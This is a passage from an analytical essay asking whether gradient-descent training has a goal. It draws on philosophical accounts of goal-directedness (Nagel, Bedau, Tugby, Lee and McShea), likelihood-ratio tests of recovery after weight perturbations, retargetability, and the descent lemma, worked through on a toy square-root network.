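| System | Recovers (Flint) | Plans (Ngo) | Learns about its environment (Kosoy) | Searches (Hubinger and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal bar | Yes | No | No | No |
| Program that resets a variable | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gradient descent with small steps | Yes | No | In part | Yes |
| Gradient descent that overshoots without limit | No | No | No | Yes |

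The bar and the training program differ less sharply than the table suggests. The square-root program in Flint's essay calculates the value of the objective at every step, but only the slope affects the next estimate. Without the line that calculates the objective, the program would produce the same estimates, and it is debatable whether it would still represent the objective explicitly. Shah sees it as an advantage of Flint's approach that search has no special role.

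Even if training is a search, the trained network may not itself search. Hubinger and colleagues treat whether it does as a separate question, and use the term "mesa-optimizer" for a network that does. The loss recovering doesn't help answer that question, because the update rule would lower the loss whether or not the network searches.

### Can anyone measure goal-directedness?

All these tests assume there is a fact about whether a system is aiming at something. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a particular formal model fits the system.

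Rajcic and Søgaard mainly criticize a definition by MacDermott and colleagues. Under this definition, a system is directed toward a goal to the extent that assuming it optimizes for that goal predicts its behaviour well. For example, a mouse that keeps moving toward the cheese in a maze scores highly, and one that wanders at random scores low. Rajcic and Søgaard replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Every move is now equally good, so random wandering is indistinguishable from the best strategy. MacDermott and colleagues have a result that rules out goals a system cannot affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that what counts as affecting a goal depends on how one sets up the model.

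Training on a completely flat loss would be similar. The loss would have its old value immediately after any change to the weights, even without gradient descent.

They also argue that the same behaviour can fit broader or narrower descriptions of a system's target. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or something to eat, and its behaviour in the maze fits all three. Likewise, when a training run returns to √2, its target could be low loss, a positive θ near √2, or the function 2x. Further disturbances can rule some of these out. If someone overwrites θ with −1 and the run ends at −√2, the positive value was not the target. But low loss and the function 2x both remain possible, and one can always draw finer distinctions between targets than the tests so far have checked.

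Looking inside the system may not settle the question either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither linear nor non-linear classifiers did better than chance. They conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many different ways for a probe to recognize it. The evidence is fairly weak, since a better method of reading the weights might succeed, and they acknowledge that the classifiers' limits could explain the result.

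The experiment is more informative about trained networks than about the training process. A programmer wrote gradient descent's loss function into the code, so nobody needs a probe to find it. This favours applying Hubinger and colleagues' approach to the training process, even if it would be hard to apply to the finished network.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. They recommend simulations where researchers can look for features such as persistence without first deciding what the system's goal is. Recovery from perturbation is one such feature. Two researchers can agree that a run's loss rose to 1 and fell back to 0.001 but disagree about whether low loss was its goal, much as they might about a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl.

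## Attempts to separate having a goal from returning to equilibrium

The marble in the bowl was a problem for philosophers decades before anyone compared it with neural networks. In the mid-twentieth century, several of them wanted to say what a woodpecker hunting for grubs has in common with a torpedo homing in on a ship, without appealing to hidden purposes or future causes. Like Flint, they looked at how a system behaves when something interferes with it.

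### Persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, trace the approach to a few writers. Sommerhoff argued in 1950 that a goal-directed system must be able to modify its behaviour to reach its target. Braithwaite proposed plasticity as the test in 1953, meaning that the system moves toward its goal in varied circumstances. Ernest Nagel combined plasticity with persistence.

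Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, calls a system plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different routes. The system is persistent if it compensates for disturbances, within some range, that would otherwise prevent the outcome. Nagel's example was the water content of human blood, which stays near 90%. If someone drinks a lot of water, the kidneys take water out of the blood faster and the muscles release less into it.

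The toy network passes both tests with √2 as the outcome. The two tests are equivalent for plain gradient descent because, as Kosoy pointed out, a push only gives it a new starting point.

A marble in a bowl also passes the test. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the side and rolls back if someone flicks it. A pendulum with friction comes to rest at its lowest point however the wind pushes it. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, the philosopher Mark Bedau calls the task of excluding such cases the "equilibrium problem".

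Flint accepts a ball in a valley as an optimizing system, but Nagel thought that a concept covering nearly every process would be superfluous. Bedau adds that counting every equilibrium system as goal-directed would assign the wrong goals to broken ones. For example, a faulty thermostat that always brings a room to 20° would have 20° as its goal.

Bedau also rejects the simple proposal that a system has a goal only if people care where it ends up. Undiscovered organisms have goals that interest nobody, and caring where a marble ends up does not give it a goal.

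### Making the pendulum more complicated

Nagel's remedy was to require that the variables be independent, meaning that, within limits, the value of one at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others. He hoped that marbles and pendulums would be too simple to meet this requirement. He did not make clear which variables had to be independent, so Bedau tries one reading after another.

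On the most straightforward reading, at least two independent variables must govern the system. This excludes an idealized pendulum, but not one whose bob hangs from a rubber band that changes length with temperature, because temperature and gravity vary independently. A pendulum hanging from a balloon also passes, because gravity weakens slightly as the balloon rises and air pressure affects how high it floats. Neither seems any closer to having a goal than an ordinary pendulum. Most real pendulums would pass too, since air resistance and other influences vary independently of gravity.

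In these examples only gravity brings the bob back, whereas the kidneys and the muscles both help to correct the blood. Bedau gives a counterexample to the idea that two independent restoring forces make the difference between having a goal and lacking one. If a pendulum has a steel bob and a magnet underneath, gravity and magnetism both pull the bob toward its resting point, but the magnet does not give the pendulum a goal. Weight decay can similarly add a second pull on the weights during training, toward zero, and it would be odd if this turned descent into the pursuit of a goal.

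Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated would exclude gravity and the magnet, which do not work together, but it would also exclude Nagel's own example. The kidneys and muscles don't coordinate either, since each responds only to the concentration of water in the blood. Bedau adds that certain complex equilibrium systems would still meet the requirement.

A different reading requires the restoring forces to be independent of the deflecting ones. All the pendulums fail this requirement, because the force that returns the bob depends on how far something has pushed it. But most things that do have goals fail for the same reason, since a working system persists by matching its correction to the disturbance.

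Nagel responded to this difficulty by adding an exception. The deflecting and restoring variables must be independent, except for any balance that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Its weighted arms swing outward as the engine speeds up, which reduces the supply of steam. If the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, because the two are linked only by the connection someone built, not by any known law of nature.

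Bedau replies that if the bowl were shattered, nothing would return the marble to where it was. The balance between pushes and corrections therefore depends on the structure of that system too, so the marble and bowl satisfy the condition just as the engine and governor do.

The last proposal, from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, is that the causal connection between disturbance and correction must not be simple and direct. Bedau imagines a contrived pendulum that meets this condition. Its steel bob hangs from a rubber band above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge sets the band's temperature. One could keep adding indirect connections, but the device would still be a pendulum and would not have a goal.

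### Adding value

Bedau concludes that equilibrium systems lack value rather than complexity. A woodpecker benefits from finding grubs, and the people using a steam engine benefit from its steady speed, but a marble can settle in a bowl without anything benefiting.

To support this, Bedau imagines a creature that keeps its balance using an organ that contains a marble-like object in a bowl, or people who use a marble in a bowl to check whether a surface is stable. The marble moves exactly as before, but because it now benefits the creature or the people, it has a function and belongs to a system with a goal. Placing the same marble inside a larger but valueless system, such as a complicated solar system, would not have this effect.

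By the same reasoning, a training run is part of a goal-directed system when engineers use it to get a network they want. Observing that the loss recovers could not establish this, because the loss might recover in the same way without benefiting anyone.

The proposal has trouble with goals that are bad for everyone. In 1950 Rosenblueth and Wiener, two pioneers of cybernetics, pointed out that a weapon might hunt innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions. Tugby uses the example to argue that a designer's intention does not settle a system's goal. The example also counts against Bedau, because the weapon may steer around every obstacle to reach its victims even though nobody intended their deaths or benefits from them.

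Bedau could reply that the weapon still has its designer's goal and is malfunctioning, like the faulty thermostat. But then an observer who relied on its behaviour under disturbance would infer the wrong goal, and would have to know its history to find the right one.

Bedau also concedes in a note that a system need not actually be of value, since someone might merely have believed or intended it to be. But intending something already involves having a goal. Tugby objects that accounts of this kind explain one goal-related notion in terms of another. Bedau anticipates a related objection, that it is circular to define value and purpose in terms of each other, and replies that a theory of interlocking concepts can still be informative. Even if it can, it does not provide a test for goals that assumes nothing about goals.

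### Measuring by degree

Lee and McShea go the other way. They put the search for a dividing line on hold and ask how persistent and how plastic a system is. Their measure of persistence is

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where N is the number of moves a system makes in some region, G is the number that bring it closer to the goal, and R is the share that would do so by chance. Random movement scores 0, and a system whose every move brings it closer scores 1. On an open line R is 0.5, but walls and corners change it by limiting the available moves.

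To try this on a person, they hid a heat source under a metal plate marked with a grid. A subject looked for it by touch, using one finger and moving along the grid lines, and repeated the search 40 times with the source in new places. On average, the subject first noticed the heat at a distance of 3.92 grid units, about 10 centimetres. The results for four distances were:

| Distance from the source (grid units) | Moves toward it | Expected by chance (R) | Persistence |
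|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 89 of 136 | 37.9% | 0.44 |
| 3–4 | 85 of 120 | 44.2% | 0.48 |
| 5–6 | 72 of 132 | 46.6% | 0.15 |
| 8–9 | 19 of 38 | 45.2% | 0.09 |

In the second row, for example, 70.8% of the moves went toward the source, and (0.708 − 0.442) / (1 − 0.442) is about 0.48. Persistence was clearly higher where the subject could feel the heat. Persistence did not drop to zero farther out, probably because the subject could see the plate's edges and tended to move away from them into unexplored territory.

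Lee and McShea also analysed recordings of *E. coli* swimming in a channel where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily toward one end. They checked each bacterium's position every half second. Along most of the channel, persistence was only about 0.04, meaning that roughly 52 in 100 moves went toward the higher concentration.

Plasticity measures how directly a system gets to its goal from different distances. Lee and McShea plot the length of the path against the starting distance, fit a straight line with slope S, and calculate

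Q = 1/S

A system that always takes the shortest route has a slope of 1 and a plasticity of 1. The person's slope was 5.67, so each extra unit of starting distance added almost six steps to the search. The person's plasticity was 0.176. The bacteria's plasticity was 0.714 for reaching one line across the channel and 0.502 for reaching another, closer to the high-concentration end.

The bacteria had low persistence and high plasticity, while the person had the reverse. Lee and McShea take this as a sign that goal-directedness has at least two partly independent components. They illustrate this more clearly with a thought experiment in which someone who zigzags toward a goal may get slightly closer with almost every step and still take a very long route.

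The plasticity figures for bacteria deserve some caution. Lee and McShea chose the finishing lines arbitrarily, so there is no reason to think the bacteria were trying to reach them. They also counted only the bacteria that arrived during the recording, which favours short paths. Lee and McShea warn against comparing species across such different set-ups and say that no score by itself can show that a system has a goal.

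The marble shows why that warning matters. A later paper, *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness* (McShea, 2023), accepts that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed to some degree, though in a very simple way. Yet a marble in a bowl of thick oil rolls straight to the bottom without overshooting, so it scores 1 for both persistence and plasticity. If the marble instead rolls back and forth, and each swing takes it half as far from the bottom as the one before, its total path is three times its starting distance and its plasticity is 0.33, still above the person's. McShea suggests that a complete measure might also take into account the complexity of whatever guides the system and how precisely the system can follow it.

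The toy network also gets the highest possible scores when it starts at θ = 1 and moves toward √2. If someone resets it to −1, however, every step takes it further from √2, so its persistence with respect to √2 is −1. Its persistence with respect to low loss is still 1, because every step lowers the loss. Someone has to specify the goal before using these measures, so the measures can't be used to determine which target set training has.

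### What would have happened otherwise

Persistence and plasticity are easiest to observe in systems that succeed. A machine can have a target and overshoot it every time, like the toy run that starts at θ = 23. Tugby calls this the problem of failure, and thinks the best hope for a behavioural account is to appeal to what the system would have done in other circumstances. On this view, a cat crouching at an empty mousehole has the goal of catching a mouse if it would have caught one that appeared.

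Tugby then shows how such claims go wrong, drawing on a parallel debate about dispositions such as fragility. Suppose the cat's owner would have offered it salmon just as the mouse came out. The cat would have abandoned the mouse, so the claim is false, although catching a mouse was the cat's goal. The offer is what philosophers call a "fink", something that removes a disposition at the moment of testing. An "antidote" leaves the disposition in place but blocks its effect, as when unusual shadows disorient a bird of prey and make it miss. A "mimicker" produces the expected behaviour without the disposition. For example, the crouching cat would have gone after a bowl of cream, although it was not waiting for cream.

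An experiment on training can run into similar trouble. If a monitoring script stops the run whenever the loss jumps, the loss never recovers, even though gradient descent would have brought it down. If the script instead reloads an earlier copy of the weights, the loss recovers at once, even with gradient descent disabled.

The obvious repair is to add "provided that no obstacle interferes". But we can't list every possible obstacle, and if we define an obstacle as anything that prevents the outcome, the claim becomes trivial because any failure to reach the goal would count as interference.

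Experimenters can avoid trivial claims of recovery by specifying the disturbance and the time allowed. For example, they can claim that after they reset θ to 1 in the toy network, the loss falls below 0.1 within 200 steps. It takes about 105. Krakovna and Kumar's definition also avoids triviality because it specifies the set of contexts in advance. These claims describe a particular kind of robustness, but they don't establish whether it amounts to having a goal.

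Tugby suggests treating goal-directedness as a real property, a power that explains what a system would do, rather than just the fact that it would do it. On this view, the cat keeps its goal even if it never catches anything. But Tugby acknowledges that if the required degree of persistence and plasticity is low, most or even all powers might count as goal-directed, in which case the marble would again count as having a goal.

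### A push that someone could remove

Neither Nagel nor Bedau discusses neural networks, so applying Nagel's last condition to gradient descent goes beyond what they wrote. In the toy network, the deflection is any change someone makes to θ, and the restoring push is the amount η∇L(θ) that the program subtracts at each step. If a programmer deletes the line that subtracts it, the deflection can occur without the push. An overwritten θ then stays where it is, because no law of nature makes a number in a computer's memory drift toward √2. Training therefore meets Nagel's condition in the same way as the steam engine, with the update rule in the role of the governor.

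The marble in a bowl also meets this condition, so the condition does not separate it from training. Deleting the update stops the program from recovering after a perturbation, just as shattering the bowl stops the marble from returning to the bottom.

Shattering the bowl destroys the landscape, whereas deleting the update leaves the loss function and the data intact. One could therefore require that it be possible to remove the push and keep the landscape. The marble also meets this condition, because aboard an orbiting space station the bowl keeps its shape but the marble floats.

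Another reply is that gravity acts by natural law, while the update is an instruction somebody wrote. McShea sees no principled way to make this distinction, since a speed governor also obeys natural laws. A computer does too, and once the code is in memory, the electronics produce each update as reliably as gravity moves the marble.

In a 1961 passage quoted by Suppes (2012) in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel left open whether the distinction always has an objective basis, noting that people once regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, also questions whether goal-directedness is a natural kind, partly because biologists seldom use the term.

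The biologist Ernst Mayr held a rival view that looks more promising for the claim that training has a goal. In his view, a goal-directed process follows an evolved program that encodes its endpoint. McShea notes that the idea extends easily to computers. Training follows a program, unlike the marble, but the toy network's code contains the loss function and not the endpoint, √2.

Nagel objected that the knee-jerk reflex follows a program without having a goal, and the program that keeps resetting a variable to zero raises the same difficulty. He also complained that we cannot observe an organism's program. Okasha finds this complaint unconvincing, because how we recognize a goal is a separate question from what it is to have one. The complaint hardly applies to training, since engineers can read the code.

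A simulated marble raises a problem for both Nagel's condition and Mayr's. In a bowl of thick oil, a marble on a gentle slope moves at a speed roughly proportional to the steepness beneath it. A program that simulates this in small time steps repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the slope from the marble's position, which is the gradient descent update. The program encodes the shape of the bowl, and a programmer could delete the line that moves the marble. If either feature were enough for having a goal, a marble would gain a goal just by being simulated.

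## The view that only return to the same solution counts

A marble and a training run both come back to a low point because they keep moving downhill. A third view of recovery is that this is true, but a return is evidence that a system has a particular target only if moving downhill would probably have led somewhere else. This view combines Flint's claim that behaviour after a disturbance can reveal a target with the critics' claim that many returns would have happened anyway.

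### Billiard balls and valleys

Flint's examples in *The ground of optimization* raise the question of how much of its earlier state a system must recover after a push. Flint excludes the billiard table because a push changes where the balls come to rest. A push can also change where a ball comes to rest in a valley with several low points, but Flint counts that ball as an optimizing system because every low point belongs to the target set. Flint also counts a tree that regrows different branches.

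By the same reasoning, the billiard table could count as an optimizing system. Friction stops the balls wherever anyone moves them, so the table always reaches a state in which nothing is moving. If a state includes the balls' speeds as well as their positions, such states are rare, since almost every possible state has at least one ball in motion. A reader of the essay suggested full pockets as another target. Without friction, the balls would keep bouncing until nearly all of them had dropped into pockets, so one could say that the table tends toward this target and friction disturbs it.

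A ball in a valley can stop only at a low point, but a billiard ball can stop almost anywhere on a flat table, so learning that the billiard ball has stopped tells us almost nothing about its position.

A training run can resemble both. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and gives the output abx for an input x. If the correct output for the input 1 is 2, the loss is (ab − 2)², which is zero for every pair of weights whose product is 2. If someone moves the weights from (1, 2) to (4, 0.5), the loss stays at zero and gradient descent leaves them there, just as a billiard ball at rest stays where someone puts it. If someone moves them to (1, 3) instead, the loss rises to 1 and gradient descent brings it back to zero. The network then doubles its input again, so its function has recovered too, but the weights settle near (0.69, 2.91) rather than returning to (1, 2).

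A run that ends at a different minimum has recovered if the target is low loss, like a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a valley, but not if the target is one particular solution. In that case it is like a billiard table, where the balls end up in different places after a nudge. Someone who holds the third view needs a way to decide how much each kind of return should count.

### How much evidence a return provides

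One way is to compare two hypotheses. On the first, the system has a particular target, such as one loss basin. On the second, which we can call mere descent, the system follows the slope from wherever the push left it, and nothing ties it to its old destination. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio:

P(return, if the system has this target) / P(return, if it is mere descent)

Its base-2 logarithm gives the evidence in bits, and each bit doubles the odds in favour of the first hypothesis. If we assume for now that a system with the target would always return to it, four simple cases come out like this:

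| What happens after the push | Probability under mere descent | Ratio | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run reaches some minimum | About 1 | About 1 | About 0 bits |
| The run returns to its old loss basin, one of 1,024 equally likely ones | 1/1,024 | 1,024 | 10 bits |
| The run returns to its old loss basin, which catches 90% of runs anyway | 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.15 bits |
| The run returns after a push too small to take it out of the basin of attraction | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

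The ten bits are a maximum. If a system with the target would return only half the time, the ratio falls to 512 and the evidence to 9 bits. If it would return 95% of the time, a failure to return in the case with 1,024 basins is about 4.3 bits of evidence against the first hypothesis. In the 90% case, a return adds less than 0.1 bits in favor of the hypothesis and a failure adds one bit against it, so that experiment can provide stronger evidence against the hypothesis than for it.

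Ten bits can also build up gradually. Suppose someone repeatedly lets the toy network settle and then overwrites θ with a random number between −3 and 3. Plain gradient descent with small steps ends at √2 if the number is positive and at −√2 if it is negative, so each return to √2 has a probability of one half, and ten in a row have a probability of 1/1,024. Plain gradient descent will therefore almost certainly fail to return ten times in a row, but a version with an extra line of code that makes any negative estimate positive will succeed every time.

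Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, used a similar comparison to decide whether a moving object is better described as an agent or a device. The object moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacts to its last move and to whatever is in the cell in front of it. An agent heads for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. They gave the two descriptions equal odds at the start, calculated how probable the object's path was under each, and used Bayes' rule to update the odds.

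A path straight to the magenta balloon favoured "agent" by about 9.9 bits (6.85 nats), while running in circles for 25 steps favoured "device" by about 28 bits. The blue balloon result is more relevant to the third view. The object took 66 steps to get there when 36 would have been enough, but its path still favoured "agent" by 16.6 bits, because the balloon was hard to reach and simple reactions would rarely have led to it.

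Newton's laws directly predict the path of a falling stone. A goal of reaching the ground would not by itself explain why the stone follows a parabola and not some other path. Reaching the ground is therefore no evidence that the stone has a goal, and by the same reasoning, a training run's arrival at some minimum is no evidence that training has one.

### The size and aim of the push

A return to one basin out of 1,024 gives ten bits only if the push made all 1,024 equally likely. Descent might reach a basin in one run in 1,024 from fresh random weights and still reach it in every run that starts close to its centre. The bits should be calculated from the probability that descent returns to the basin from where the push left the weights.

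In the toy network, we can calculate this exactly. Suppose the run has settled at θ = √2 and we subtract a random amount from θ, with every amount up to some maximum equally likely. Descent returns θ to √2 unless the subtraction takes it past the hilltop at zero.

| Largest possible push | Chance that descent returns to √2 | Most evidence from one return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 bits |
| 2 | 70.7% | 0.5 bits |
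| 4 | 35.4% | 1.5 bits |
| 10 | 14.1% | 2.8 bits |

Larger pushes are more informative here, but only up to a point. Flint notes that even a very robust optimizing system stops moving toward its old target if pushed far enough. Suppose that after a very large push, a system with the target would return only once in 500 tries, and mere descent once in 1,024. A return then gives about one bit of evidence that the system has the target, and a failure gives almost none. The best pushes are large enough to keep mere descent from returning but small enough that a system with the target still could.

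The direction of a push matters as much as its size, so even a large random push can be a weak test. Suppose the toy network had 99 extra weights that never affected its output. A push of length 5 in a random direction would be spread over all 100 weights and would typically change θ by only about 0.5. It would carry θ across the hill about 0.2% of the time, so a return would be worth about 0.003 bits. The same push aimed straight at the hill would move θ to −3.59, and descent alone would never bring it back.

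The jump in the loss can also mislead. Suppose someone corrupts the toy network's training example so that the correct output is −2 instead of 2, then trains on it for 1,000 steps with η = 0.001. The corrupted loss is lowest at θ = 0, and θ shrinks from 1.414 to about 0.0003. Measured on the original example, the loss has risen to almost 4. But θ is still positive, so once someone restores the correct example, descent takes θ back to √2, and the loss is below 0.1 again within 1,200 steps. This recovery gives zero bits, however impressive it looks after such a long, structured disturbance, because descent from 0.0003 was certain to produce it.

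Adding random noise of typical size 0.01 at the lowest point, just before restoring the example, would change that. θ would be almost equally likely to be positive or negative, so a return to √2 would count for about one bit. The noise would hardly affect the loss, but it would remove the only remaining information about where the run had been.

### What recovery can reveal if we already know the code

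An engineer who has read the training code might find all this pointless. Ten bits of evidence multiply the odds by 1,024, which turns odds of one to a million into about one to 1,000. But someone who is certain that training is mere descent starts from odds of zero, which no evidence can change.

The engineer can also copy the run, push the copy in exactly the same way, feed it the same data and see whether it returns. The probability of a return under mere descent is then either 0 or 1. If the copy returns, the original's return is no evidence against mere descent. If it doesn't, something other than the known code affected the original run, perhaps a script that reloads an old set of weights. Such a script would explain the return better than mere descent in every test of this kind, but it would not make the system any more goal-directed. The ratio misses this possibility because it compares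 only two hypotheses, and neither includes the script.

Even if descent alone could not explain a return to the same solution, the return would be limited evidence of agency. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on the theory of agency, argues that a system may compensate for disturbances and return to an attractor without being organized to anticipate anything. It treats goal-directedness as the tendency of self-maintaining systems to keep themselves going, and warns against reducing it to a target that a designer imposes from outside. The loss function in training is such a target.

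A defender of the third view can reply that someone can know the update rule without knowing where it leads. Nobody can tell from the code of a large network whether descent has one likely destination or thousands, and perturbing runs is a way to find out. This is a good reason to do the experiments, but they then study where descent leads rather than whether training is more than descent. Suppose 90 out of 100 strongly perturbed runs return to the same loss basin. If mere descent sends 90% of runs there anyway, the returns are no evidence against mere descent. Together, they are still good evidence that descent on this landscape has a narrow destination.

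The likelihood ratio therefore conflicts with Flint's definition, under which a process that nearly always reaches the same small region is a better optimizing system than one whose runs scatter over 1,024 basins. The more consistent process gets almost no credit under the ratio because its returns were so predictable, and a ball in a valley with a single low point gets none.

The ratio measures whether anything besides the slope draws a system back to its old solution, while Flint's definition concerns whether the system has a narrow destination, whatever the cause. The code for plain gradient descent uses only the slope to update the system, so measured rates of return are mainly evidence about whether the system has a narrow destination.

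Even someone who knows the code may find it useful to describe training by its target. Orseau and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a thermostat, which can be described equally briefly by its reaction (start heating when the room is too cold) or by its goal (keep the room near a set temperature). Gradient descent looks like a similar borderline case, since "subtract a multiple of the slope" and "make the loss low" are both short. Orseau and colleagues also mention a network that plays Go without searching ahead. Describing its mechanism takes a huge list of weights, while describing its goal, to win, takes a few words. Their probabilities explicitly depend on the observer, so an engineer who can simulate a training run may reasonably judge the same return differently from one who can only watch its loss.

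### Is the same solution too much to ask?

Full size is a good target for a tree, but a tree that reached it by growing different branches would fail a test that required the same ones. The mouse that Rajcic and Søgaard describe raises the same difficulty, since its run to the cheese is consistent with both broad and narrow goals.

Requiring identical weights can produce high scores that mean little. If a large perturbation made all 3,628,800 orderings of a ten-neuron layer equally likely, a return to the original ordering would score 21.8 bits. This would be strong evidence of a pull toward that ordering, but the order of the neurons doesn't affect what the network does.

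Relaxing the target from the same basin to the same function solves this problem, but a return then counts for fewer bits. If 256 of the 1,024 equally likely basins compute the same function, a return to that function counts for at most 2 bits, compared with 10 for a return to the original basin. The more common the function is among low-loss networks, the less a return to it counts.

Returning to exactly the same weights is also impossible for many training runs. *Defining capability and alignment in gradient descent*, an essay from 2020, describes a hypothetical optimizer whose step size never shrinks, so it circles a minimum without settling on it. Since undisturbed runs of this kind never settle on one set of weights, it would be unfair to require disturbed runs to do so. A test of recovery has to allow at least as much variation as undisturbed training produces.

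The essay also compares two runs of gradient descent that differ only in their starting weights. One reaches the best minimum on the landscape and the other a worse one, but the slope is zero at both. The essay proposes that gradient descent's real objective is a zero slope. On this account, both runs succeed equally well, though the second is less useful to its designer. By the same reasoning, a perturbed run that settled in a different basin would also have met its objective.

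The essay's author later said that the proposed form of this objective was wrong, and the toy network shows one problem with it. As θ moves from 0.1 toward √2, the steepness first rises from about 0.8 to about 4.4, so descent does not steadily reduce it. The hilltop at θ = 0 also has a slope of zero, but the slightest push sends descent away from it. The objective would have to exclude points like that one, although the comparison between the two minima would still hold after the correction.

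How strictly the target is defined also affects what a failed return means. In one of the paths that Orseau and colleagues examined, the object headed for the magenta balloon and then turned toward the green one. A device explained this path better than an agent with a single fixed goal, by about 40 bits, but worse than an agent that could occasionally switch goals, by about 49 bits. Similarly, a training run that ends in a new basin is evidence against a fixed solution as its target, but not against every target.

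An experimenter has to fix the target before perturbing the system. Any final arrangement of billiard balls is extremely improbable, so someone who chose the target after seeing where the balls stopped could always report an enormous optimization score. Kwok and colleagues trained an unperturbed copy of the model alongside the perturbed one, which provides a definite solution to compare with. The experimenter still has to decide in advance whether a match means the same loss basin, the same function or something looser.

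### Changing the target

A rival test changes the loss instead of the weights. If a system has the loss as its target, changing the loss should change where the system goes. Flint calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target while leaving it an optimizing system, and *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* discusses this idea alongside robustness. Changing a few of a robot's memory cells is enough to make it put a vase in a different place. Generally, no microscopic change will make a ball in a valley roll to a different place. A tree is in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require editing the DNA in every cell.

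The toy network is easy to retarget. Changing the correct output from 2 to 3 makes the run settle at √3 (about 1.732) instead of √2. With η = 0.001, the run still converges from any starting point up to about 22.4, except the hilltop and the few points whose steps land exactly on it, so it is as robust as before.

Flipping the sign of the update is an even smaller edit, but it makes the system less robust. The reversed program goes to the hilltop at zero only from starting points between −√2 and √2, and it climbs forever from anywhere further out. Flint gives a sign flip as an example of changing a robot's goal, and a robot that can carry a ball to the highest point may well be just as capable after the flip. For gradient descent, the result depends on whether the landscape has a highest point.

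*Defining capability and alignment in gradient descent* has a more formal version of the test. It measures an optimizer's capability by how much the optimizer improves its objective over a long run. The capability generalizes to a new objective if it stays about the same when only the objective changes. The essay treats this generalization as a special case of robustness, in which the perturbation affects the objective.

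If training returns to √2 after a perturbation, its target could be either low loss or a fixed number near 1.414. The move to √3 after retargeting rules out the fixed number. Retargeting also distinguishes training from the metal bar, which always evens out its temperature and would do so under any microscopic change.

The retargeting test does not exclude every trivial example. A program that keeps resetting a variable to zero will reset it to five if someone changes one character. A simulated marble will roll to a new place if someone edits the numbers that describe its bowl. Mere descent also follows any change in the loss, so a successful retargeting has a likelihood ratio of about 1, as does a return to some minimum.

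Retargetability also depends on what counts as a small change. Changing one character in a training script can switch it to a different dataset, so that it trains a translator instead of an image classifier, provided that the new data are already on the computer and the network can handle both tasks. If the data are not there, someone has to supply gigabytes of examples. Flint's definition covers the whole physical system, so the same training code could be highly retargetable on one machine and much less so on another.

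## What descent on a fixed loss guarantees

Gradient descent on a fixed loss does not always end at a local minimum, though people who say that recovery shows nothing usually assume it does. The likelihood comparison relied on this assumption too, since it gave mere descent a probability of about 1 of reaching a local minimum. Part of the assumption is a theorem, but the rest depends on the shape of the loss surface and is false for some networks.

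### Why the loss falls

Imagine steps so small that θ moves continuously downhill, at the rate dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). By the chain rule, the loss then changes at the rate

dL/dt = ∇L · dθ/dt = −‖∇L‖²

where ‖∇L‖ is the length of the gradient. A squared length is never negative, so the loss never rises, and it falls wherever the gradient is not zero. At θ = 1 in the toy network, for example, the slope is −4 and the loss falls at a rate of 16.

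Real steps have a finite length, and the slope can change along the way. A loss is β-smooth if moving the parameters by a distance r changes the gradient by at most βr. In a set of 2025 lecture notes, *Optimization*, the computer scientist Danica Sutherland shows that this limits the loss after any move δ:

L(θ + δ) ≤ L(θ) + ∇L(θ) · δ + (β/2)‖δ‖²

The first two terms on the right follow the slope in a straight line, and the last allows for the worst possible upward bend. Substituting a gradient step, δ = −η∇L(θ), gives

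L(θ − η∇L) ≤ L(θ) − η(1 − ηβ/2)‖∇L‖²

If η is less than 2/β, the bracket is positive and every step lowers the loss unless the gradient is zero. For the toy network's first step from θ = 1, β is about 4.1 and the inequality gives a minimum decrease of 0.015967. The actual decrease is 0.015968.

This result, known as the descent lemma, holds wherever a step starts, so it applies straight after a perturbation. It also limits how long the gradient can stay large. If the loss can never go below some value L_min, all the falls together cannot exceed L(θ₀) − L_min, where θ₀ is the point where the push left the weights. Adding up the falls gives

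η(1 − ηβ/2) × (‖∇L(θ₀)‖² + ‖∇L(θ₁)‖² + …) ≤ L(θ₀) − L_min

An endless sum of squares can stay below a fixed limit only if its terms shrink to zero, so the gradient tends to zero.

The lemma relates the loss after each step to the loss just before that step, not to the loss before the perturbation. Suppose a perturbation raises the loss from 0.1 to 5, and training then lowers it to 4.9, where the gradient vanishes. The lemma allows this outcome, which would not count as recovery.

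### Where the square-root program ends up

Flint's program for finding √2 is simple enough to check completely. If x is the current estimate, each step is

x ← x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2) = x(1.008 − 0.004x²)

The program repeats this until the slope is within 10⁻⁸ of zero. According to *The ground of optimization*, the program works from "any number whatsoever", but the formula gives a more mixed picture:

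| Estimate overwritten with | Next values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.004, 1.008, … | Reaches √2 |
| −1 | −1.004, −1.008, … | Reaches −√2 |
| 0 | None | Stops at 0, where the loss is 4 |
| √252 (about 15.87) | 0 | Stops at 0 |
| 30 | −77.8, about 1,800, … | Crashes |

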